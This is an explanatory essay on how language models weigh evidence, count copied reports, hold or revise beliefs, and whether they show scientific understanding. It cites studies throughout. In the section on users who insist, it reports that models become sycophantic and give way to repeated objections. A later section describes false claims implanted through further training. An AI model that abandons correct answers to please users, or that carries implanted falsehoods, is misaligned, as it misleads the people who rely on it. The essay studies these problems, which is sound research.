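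Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared how source reliability and repetition influence language models. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, attributed the tables to different sources, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. If the same thing happens with real subjects, a model that usually favours better sources could still favour the goldfish myth because the myth appears more often.

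### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' theorem gives an exact answer for simple cases. In terms of odds, it says:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if the claim is false).

For example, someone has a credence of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) that a museum is open on Mondays. She then reads a visitor's report that it was closed last Monday, which is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Her odds should fall to 4.75 to 1, a credence of about 0.83. If a second visitor who went separately reports the same thing, the odds fall to about 1.19 to 1, a credence of 0.54. Ten independent reports would bring her credence close to zero.

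If ten websites merely copy the first visitor's report, her credence should stay at 0.83. They would have copied it whether or not the visitor was right, so the copies add no evidence.

People often mistake agreement between connected sources for independent confirmation, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several experiments in which they did so. The mistake matters because copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales examined 200,000 news articles in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet.

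### Whether models count copies

The best current models can account for copied reports almost perfectly when the problem includes all the numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave six models puzzles about a hidden fact that was either 0 or 1. Two sources each issued three reports about it, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Depending on the puzzle, the errors in a source's reports were independent, partly shared or completely shared. If the starting probability is 0.5 and all six reports say 1, the correct answer is 0.98 with independent errors but only 0.78 with completely shared errors, because each source is then repeating a single report.

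Claude Opus 5.5 missed the correct probability by more than 0.001 in two of 2,976 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in one. Both gave a paraphrase of an earlier report no more weight than an exact copy. The other models did worse. When each source only repeated itself, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a source's three reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. With Haiku's weighting, the answer to the puzzle above would be 0.97 instead of 0.78. GPT-6 Luna often returned the starting probability unchanged.

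Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while the researchers ran Haiku and Luna with reasoning switched off, so this setting may explain part of the gap. The puzzles are also exercises in probability, and a student can get such an exercise right and still believe a rumour because ten friends repeat it. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of numbers, Opus came within 0.001 of the target in only 319 of 998 puzzles, and Sol in 435. The target still relied on the exact figures, which the models no longer had, so these results are weak evidence of a failure.

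In an experiment closer to reading the news, Metales and colleagues showed four older models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had little evidence except the reports. The table gives the percentage of these claims each model accepted. For the last column, the researchers told the model in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
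|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but seems to have overreacted to it, because three copies of a story are worth as much as one report, and Pro had accepted 64% of the claims after one report. The forced choice between "true" and "false" may explain much of this. When Pro could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies, and none after three copies with the note. With that option, it treated the copies roughly as one report when the note identified them, but as more than one when it had to notice the copying itself.

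### Evidence of varying quality

Reports also vary in quality. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions with passages of good or bad evidence. On the science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 without a passage and 0.986 with a correct one. It fell to 0.875 when the researchers replaced every sentence of the passage with one that contradicted it. An irrelevant passage, which should have made no difference, lowered confidence more, to 0.861.

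GPT-3.5-turbo's results look worse in arithmetic, where a misleading solution raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. But the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave after reading the passage. If someone first says a museum is open, then says she is 90% sure it is closed, her confidence that it is open has fallen to 10%. GPT-3.5-turbo may likewise have switched to the answer in the misleading solution. To test whether a model updates correctly, researchers have to measure its confidence in the same claim before and after it reads the passage.

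Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source, gave more detail, was recent, or described a controlled experiment. Confidence should rise with these features, although the models could judge the passages only from their text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing confirms that the message came from that source.

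*Evidence Integration* also reports that models adopt an error more often if they already found it plausible. This is a practical danger, but it is also consistent with Bayes' theorem. If a message is four times as likely when a certain answer is right as when it is wrong, it should raise the probability of that answer from 0.2 to 0.5, or from 0.001 to only 0.004. A model that adopts a plausible falsehood may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly but starting from a bad estimate.

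### Neighbouring facts

Misleading context can easily change a model's answer, even to a question it otherwise always answers correctly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

To predict which answers would survive, the researchers wrote about eight related questions for each fact and computed a score:

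score = share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares for the related questions.

A model scores 0.71 if it always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The researchers then tested four models on facts that each had answered correctly every time. In one test, the model read a conversation in which other agents either gave a wrong answer or said true things about a similar person, such as Leibniz when the answer was Newton. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 28.8% on roughly the lowest-scoring third of the facts and by 17.6% on an equally large group with the highest scores. For the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, accuracy fell by 22.6% and 11.3%, respectively.

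Some of this loss doesn't count against the models, because agreement among several agents is some evidence for an answer. But true statements about Leibniz are no reason to doubt an answer about Newton. The score, which Xu and colleagues call "Neighbor-Consistency Belief", counts correct answers to the related questions. It doesn't quite measure coherence, since a perfectly coherent set of mistakes would score zero. The experiment therefore supports the more modest conclusion that a model holds on to a fact better when it knows more about the subject.

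Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring the relation between beliefs. They start from a philosophical theory on which a belief is stable if it stays probable given anything else that the believer does not reject. Their measure turns this into a matter of degree:

stability = share of the other statements the model does not reject that would leave its credence in the belief above a threshold.

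For instance, a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but not have ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief about Paris. If a belief survives 176 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.88. Across the 12 models tested, the average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about cities, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

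The researchers estimated these credences by applying a three-way probe for true, false and neither to sentences of the form "Given x, P". A different method ranked beliefs similarly but put most stabilities close to 1, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the stability values.

### Users who insist

Dies and colleagues then tested whether less stable beliefs change more under pressure. They paired beliefs with about the same probability but different stability, and had a disagreeing user challenge each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only about 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, and in 24 of the 36 cases the 95% interval included zero. The measure counted increases in support for the first answer as movement, so it does not show how often the models gave way.

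A user who says "I think that's wrong" provides some evidence that the model is wrong, but not much, because people also object to true statements. If the objection is twice as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right, a credence of 0.95 should fall to about 0.90. If the user repeats the objection without a new reason, the repetition is like a copy of the museum visitor's report, and the credence should not change. A model that keeps its answer after two such objections but changes it after a third is responding to something other than evidence.

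Training that rewards agreeable replies may be part of the cause. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *Wavering Oracles* (2026), that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

A model that agrees with a false claim may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reconsider its reply after the misleading conversation, its loss of accuracy on the low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%. But the request itself might have hinted that something was wrong. One could check this by making the same request after correct answers and counting how many the model abandons.

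### Facts implanted by training

Further training can change a model's answers more lastingly than a conversation. In a 2025 study that Metales and colleagues describe, Churina and colleagues further trained Qwen 2.5 models on text containing false claims. The number of answers that flipped rose sharply as the share of false claims increased.

One would expect this from the next-token loss, because each copy of an article adds its own loss to the total. Ten copies of one report therefore count as much as ten independent reports. Developers can remove duplicates before training, but reworded copies are harder to detect. The detector that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten.

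New facts may also remain poorly connected to the rest of what a model has learned. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts that it had mostly got wrong before. After training on many paraphrases of each fact, it answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, but only 30.9% when the context was misleading. Training the model to give the same answer in many different contexts raised its accuracy in misleading contexts to 60.6%.

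These facts were true, so their fragility came from how the model had learned them. A model might likewise abandon an implanted falsehood under questioning because of how it was taught, rather than because the model recognised it as false. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could implant true and false facts by the same method and compare how often the model abandons each.

### Whether norms of belief revision apply to models

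Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models are "arational", like toasters, meaning that norms of rationality do not apply to them. Unlike a person, a toaster is not irrational for failing to respond to good evidence.

Hofweber and colleagues base their answer on what a belief is supposed to do. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if she believes it and it is false, her belief is defective. A base model's internal states only have to help predict text, so a false representation of the world is not defective if it helps with prediction. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a base model learns from text that contradicts itself, so a model that reproduces those contradictions is doing what it was built to do. They therefore conclude that coherence norms do not apply to base models but can apply to models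 with further training for truthfulness.

A system that aims at truth has a mathematical reason to be coherent, which the philosopher James Joyce gave in 1998. A system with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not has a total squared error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 if it rains and 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 if it stays dry. The coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4 are closer to the truth in both cases, with errors of 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the world is like.

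A weakness of this account is that it depends so much on the developer's purpose. Hofweber and colleagues hold that training can give a model beliefs if the text was chosen for its truth, but not if the text merely happens to be true. Two developers could then use the same text for different reasons and end up with identical networks, only one of which could be irrational. Philosophers who explain a thing's function by its history accept such results, but others will see them as a reason to look for the norms in what the model does.

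Hofweber and colleagues also deny that Bayesian updating applies to present models, on the grounds that we have no clear notion of evidence for a model. When a developer edits or retrains a model, its beliefs change, but not because it responded to a reason. Their argument is plausible for changes to the weights but less convincing for reports in a prompt. They count what people learn from others in conversation as evidence, and a model receives a user's report in much the same way.

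Even if updating norms do not apply to an edit, coherence norms can apply to its result. If a developer changes a model's belief that Paris is in France to a belief that Paris is in Italy, a model that aims at truth should not still hold that the Louvre is in both Paris and France. Hofweber and colleagues report that in a separate experiment by Hase and colleagues (2024), current methods of changing a model's beliefs fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do.

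Matching the right answers is also different from being subject to a norm. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that networks can come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but that this does not show that training updates their weights by Bayes' theorem, or that a network is irrational when it departs from those predictions. The network might just be inaccurate, like a badly made thermometer.

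### Evidential support or the prevailing view

When a model rejects a document's claim that water is an element, it may be responding to the evidence that water is H2O or repeating the prevailing view in its training text. The puzzles about hidden facts show that some models can respond to evidence, since no prevailing view about those facts existed. But they do not show that a model uses this ability when it already remembers an answer, as it does for water.

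The two explanations also overlap. Most people who accept that water is H2O have never split water into its elements. They rely on textbooks, which is reasonable because many chemists have checked the claim independently. A model that relied on the prevailing view would be doing something similar, provided that it gave less weight to writers who had only copied one another. Some models do this for reports in a prompt when told about the copying. The next-token loss does not itself give copied text less weight, though a network might still learn to treat some kinds of text as more reliable than others.

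A better test, which none of the studies above ran, would use popular misconceptions. Researchers could choose a myth and an uncontroversial truth to which a model assigns the same credence, then give the model equally strong evidence against each. If the model responds to evidential support, its credence in both should fall by the same amount. It should also fall further after a careful experiment than after an anecdote, but no further when ten websites report the same experiment than when one does.

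### True news that postdates training

A model that holds on to well-supported claims can go wrong when the world changes. Suppose a model's training ended a year ago, and a user shows it a report that a country's prime minister has resigned. Suppose also that the report is 20 times more likely if she has resigned than if she hasn't. If the model starts with a credence of 0.99 that she is still in office, the report should lower it only to 0.83, and the model may tell the user that the report is mistaken.

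The model updates correctly but starts from the wrong credence. If prime ministers of that country have a 25% chance of leaving office in any given year, the model should start at 0.75, and the report should then lower its credence to 0.13. To start there, the model needs the date and has to treat the holder of an office as more likely to change than the composition of water.

Metales and colleagues compared false claims about known facts with legitimate updates to known facts. After seeing three copied reports, phi4 accepted 24% of the falsehoods and 20% of the updates. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 31% and 39%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16% and 11%. The researchers invented the updates for the experiment, so the models could not have checked them and could not fairly be expected to tell the two kinds of claim apart. Still, the resistance that protected these models from most of the falsehoods also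 made them reject most of the updates.

Making a model more resistant to misleading context could therefore make it worse at accepting news. Xu and colleagues tested only facts that do not change over time, and they warn that their training method could also make false information harder to correct. A model that can search the web can do better by looking for a second report that is not based on the first.

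## How this compares with scientific understanding

A model that can search the web may find a second report that a prime minister has resigned. The report helps it judge whether she resigned, but not why, or whether she would have stayed on if she had won last week's vote. Scientists want to know why things happen and what would have happened under other conditions, and critics often say that language models cannot supply such answers. A fair comparison has to consider that scientists also accept most of what they believe because other people told them, and could not explain all of it.

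### What scientific understanding requires

Carl Hempel, a leading philosopher of scientific explanation, thought understanding was only a psychological by-product of science and that philosophers could ignore it. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues side with later philosophers who have tried to say what understanding is.

People often describe understanding as "seeing" how things hang together. Chen and colleagues report that James Woodward explains this metaphor as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands a pendulum can say both that a string four times as long would double the time of each swing and that a heavier weight would make no difference.

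Henk de Regt proposes a test: a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Suppose someone puts a sealed tin of air on a fire. A person who understands the theory that gases consist of moving molecules can see that the molecules will speed up and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. A program that solved the equations would give the exact pressure, but that alone would not pass de Regt's test. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and the test suits mathematical theories best.

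Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can rest on false idealisations or only on what is accurate in them. Physics students, for example, learn about ramps without friction, although no such ramp exists. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues argue that if idealised models and false theories gave no understanding, much of past and present science would give none. Newton's theory of gravity is not strictly true, but it explains the tides well.

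If de Regt is right, a language model could understand the tides through a theory that is strictly false. But a physicist who ignores friction knows that she is ignoring it. She expects the formula to fail for a wooden block on a rough plank, and she doesn't reject it when it does. She needs the concept of truth to treat an assumption as both false and useful. So even if understanding doesn't require a true theory, it may still require knowing that a theory can be false.

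Some philosophers also think that understanding involves conscious imagination. A person who sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn may grasp the relative sizes of the Sun and the Earth better than one who has only read that the Sun is 1.3 million times as large. Barman and colleagues reply that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. For example, people often feel they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it.

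### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A model that immediately answers that the theorem is true has almost certainly not worked through the proof Andrew Wiles completed in 1994, which is more than a hundred pages long. Most people who know that the theorem is true have not worked through the proof either, and trust the specialists who checked it.

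Nobody fully understands how a model produces an immediate answer. It plausibly combines what many writers have said about the question, giving more weight to relevant text that resembles the sources behind answers rewarded in post-training. If so, it does more than parrot one speaker, because a combination of many speakers can be more accurate than any of them. If five independent writers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. Weighting writers by reliability can help further. One writer who is right 90% of the time should outweigh five independent writers who all disagree with her and are each right 60% of the time, because her odds of 9 to 1 are higher than their combined odds of about 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵).

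Combining opinions still fails when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. It also gives the model an answer without the reasons for it. If the user asks why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, the model can describe Wiles's strategy, but it writes that explanation after the answer, so the explanation did not lead it to the answer.

If a model works out 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 before answering 408, those steps probably led to the answer, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its conclusion. Developers can also train a model on conclusions it reached through long reasoning, so that it later gives them immediately. Such a model would resemble a mathematician who worked through a proof years ago and now remembers only the result.

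People who accept a theorem on trust usually know that they have done so. After Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers found a gap, which gave well-informed people who had believed the announcement a reason to suspend judgement until he repaired it. A model may be less able than a person to tell whether it is relying on testimony or on reasons it has examined. This difference seems more important than the fact that it relies on testimony at all.

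### Contradictions in the scientific record

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, objects that no collection of scientific writing is consistent, even if it includes only good textbooks and journals, because new theories contradict the ones they replace and rival theories coexist. Scientists try to resolve these contradictions. Brette argues that a statistical model of their writing will instead output one side or the other depending on the prompt, in a confident tone each time. He concludes that neither more text nor a larger model can solve the problem.

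The age of the Earth illustrates his point. In the 1890s, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Many geologists thought that the rocks needed about 100 million years or more. Any weighted average of these estimates would have been far too low, because the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Scientists settled the matter by measuring the products of radioactive decay in rocks and meteorites, which neither side could have done in the 1890s.

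Brette's objection fits base models fairly well, since their predictions depend on the kind of document they are given. It is less convincing for models with further training. Nothing prevents such a model from comparing two claims, identifying the assumptions behind each and determining which assumption is weaker.

The example also suggests a limit that Brette doesn't mention. A human reader with a library from 1895 could not have worked out the Earth's correct age either. She could have noticed that Kelvin assumed the Earth had no internal source of heat, but she would have needed new observations to test this. When the written record lacks the decisive evidence, any reader has to look beyond it, and a model without access to instruments can at most suggest what to measure.

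### Concepts, facts and principles inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in how networks organise information. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels: a model can connect different appearances of one thing, connect things into facts, or connect facts under a principle.

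They call the lowest level conceptual understanding. Their main example is a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general. When Anthropic's researchers set the direction to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, as a concept should. The experiment does not show whether the model could recognise that the claim was false.

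At the next level, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, a network connects such concepts into facts. Its weights might link the bridge to San Francisco, so that activating one activates the other. A network can also track facts that change, as Othello-GPT did with the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that Othello-GPT represented the squares more simply than the first researchers had thought, as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Towards the end of a game it seemed to rely less on this representation, perhaps because rules that needed less computation were then good enough to predict legal moves.

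Principled understanding is the highest level. The best evidence for it comes from the small network, mentioned earlier, that switched from memorising clock-face sums to computing them. Its clock face was a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 goes once round the circle and 13 steps further. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

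cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is how many times the numbers wrap round the circle. The score is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, however, the neighbouring answers score almost as well. A larger k separates neighbours but gives high scores to some answers further away. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. The table shows how this works with k = 1 and k = 40. The real network used five values.

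| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It brings thousands of sums under one principle, works for sums that were not in the training data, and relies on geometric facts.

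The network understands rather little by Woodward's standard, though. A pupil who understood addition on a circle could say what 55 + 71 would be if the circle had 100 numbers. The network learned only about a circle of 113 numbers, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could answer. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar distinction between "crystallized" understanding, which a network acquires in training, and "fluid" understanding, which would let it find a new principle for a new kind of problem. They say that language models are generally weaker at fluid understanding, and cite the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. That evidence is out of date, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version.

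### Mixed mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz themselves caution that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92 while another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Some mechanisms in a model capture a principle, others are rough rules, and others only retrieve memorised text. They run in parallel, and the poor ones can outweigh the good ones.

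A correct answer does not show which mechanism in a language model produced it. For example, researchers studying logic puzzles found a circuit that correctly followed the form of an argument, but other mechanisms responded to whether the sentences were plausible. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument with the premise that apples are edible fruits than an equally valid one with the premises that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions.

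People also judge valid arguments more harshly when the conclusions are implausible, so this mixture does not itself prove a lack of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts, but they see little sign of such central control in models. However, their examples mostly concern what a network does within a single answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can check a rough estimate of a sum by adding the digits column by column, so it has some means of correcting a shortcut, although it may not always use it.

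### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In astronomy, accurate prediction came before explanation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits in a way that predicted them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to falling stones, much as EQUATION covers times that are missing from LOOK-UP's table. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could make the same advance from prediction to explanation.

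They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for over 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further on some correct values of the force on each planet, to see whether it would extend them as Newton's law requires:

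F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. To find out what the network had learned instead, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got a different, physically meaningless formula each time. Three of the five formulas left out distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from every sample when it was applied to the predictions of a comparison method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities.

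The network's failure seems real, although a network with evidence as varied as Newton's might have succeeded. Newton could also draw on falling bodies, the Moon and the tides. A list of positions does not reveal the mass of a light planet orbiting a heavy sun, because the planet's path hardly depends on it. Vafa and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by giving the network two correct force values from every system in the test, so that it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

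This network was trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training text includes the law of gravity, which the model can usually state and apply. Still, the result shows that a network can predict well without learning the underlying principle. The network that learned addition on a circle did learn a principle, but only when its training penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions. Whether a network learns the principle seems to depend on the task and the training, so neither example settles whether large language models do.

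Vafa and colleagues also qualify the evidence from Othello. They took networks that already predicted moves and retrained them to report the whole board. The networks often reported a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves. In another test, a transformer had to learn a new task about the game from a few examples, and the researchers checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. It scored 0.70 out of 1 after training on Othello and 0.71 without that training. These results do not contradict the probe experiments, which showed that a network can store information about the board and use it to choose moves. They suggest that the network may not use that information when it learns something new, whereas scientists do use a good theory in this way.

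### A benchmark for understanding

Barman and colleagues propose to measure understanding by what a person or a machine can do, without looking inside. Their benchmark would ask questions of three kinds about each phenomenon:

- What is the charge of the electron?
- Why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate?
- What would happen to a weight bouncing on a spring if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke?

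Answering the question about the electron only requires retrieving a fact. The question about hibernation requires an explanation, and those about the spring require using an explanation and knowing where it stops applying. Barman and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree, so a model that could answer the first two kinds of question but not the last would still understand something. They also suggest asking models questions that nobody can answer yet and scoring the replies once scientists have found the answers.

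Krenn and colleagues proposed a different test, in which an AI teacher explains a theory to a human student. The AI counts as understanding the theory if a referee then cannot tell its explanations from the student's. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher could fail because of a bad student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass. They would instead test the student with different questions before and after the lesson, and test the teacher separately. This is a clear improvement, because explaining a theory well and understanding it are different abilities.

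Barman and colleagues had not yet built the benchmark, so their paper has no results on how well models do. The benchmark's main weakness, as Beckmann and Queloz's caveat suggests, is that a model might answer from memory or by a shortcut. Barman and colleagues reply that teachers assess students by examination without inspecting their brains, but a teacher can safely assume that a student has not memorised millions of answers. A test for models would need many new questions, especially about what would happen in unfamiliar circumstances, and Barman and colleagues do recommend keeping the answers off the internet. Chen and colleagues add that a score becomes weaker evidence of understanding once developers optimise a system for it.

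### Proof and experiment

A model that recalls a fact can check it only against other facts it recalls. In mathematics, a proof can provide another check. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident they were or how many people agree with it.

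In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its models wrote, many with machine-checked proofs. A model that proves a theorem nobody has proved before cannot be repeating an expert's verdict, because no expert has given one. Such proofs can therefore separate truth from expert opinion, which most of the experiments on truth-tracking could not do.

The check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. Manuscripts without a formal proof still need human readers. A proof may also show that a theorem is true without making clear why. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the result but felt that they had learned little about why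 it is true.

Experiments provide a less conclusive check than formal proof, because their results need interpretation. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents did the engineering for a research project, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show what agents can generally do, and researchers may judge work on their own question severely. But a program can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing or support a weaker conclusion than the one its author draws. No automatic check catches these mistakes, so the agent has to ask whether the experiment could have come out differently if its conclusion were false. This is one of Woodward's questions, applied to the agent's own work.

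Proof and experiment supply much of what recall lacks, but only for a system that uses them to check its claims. Suppose a proof checker rejects a step in a model's argument. The model could try random changes until the checker accepted one. Or it could work out that the step divides by a number that might be zero, and then correct the same mistake elsewhere in the argument. Both approaches might produce a valid proof, but only the second would show that the model had understood its error.

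### Who has the understanding

When a model writes a proof, a checker verifies it and a mathematician reads it, it is not obvious which of them understands the theorem. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* distinguishes people who use AI as a tool, teams that may include AI as a collaborator, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The answer can differ across these cases. The checker understands nothing about the theorem, since it only applies rules. Without the checker, the model may have a good idea for a proof but cannot reliably tell whether it works. With the checker it can, so the ability to establish the theorem belongs to the two together.

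*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that no individual holds scientific understanding alone, and that it does not last unless people pass it on. Thousands of physicists may contribute to one experiment at a particle collider, and none of them could explain every part of it. Since each of them relies on colleagues and instruments, it would be unfair to deny that a model understands a result just because it relied on a checker or a library.

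The same paper holds that people must remain able to explain, challenge and, if necessary, reject the claims of AI systems, because a check on such systems should not rest wholly on the systems themselves. If a second copy of a model approves the first copy's proof, both may share a blind spot, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that the proof is correct. A proof checker avoids this problem for the steps of a proof but not for the question of what the theorem means.

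A group can establish a theorem even if one of its members only copied out the notes, so saying that the group understands the theorem doesn't settle whether a model in the group does. To find out what the model contributes, one can take away its tools and ask it about changes to the problem. For example, Fermat's equation has solutions when n is 2, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Someone who understands Wiles's proof can say where it would fail if n were 2, but learning from a reliable source that the theorem is true isn't enough to answer that question.
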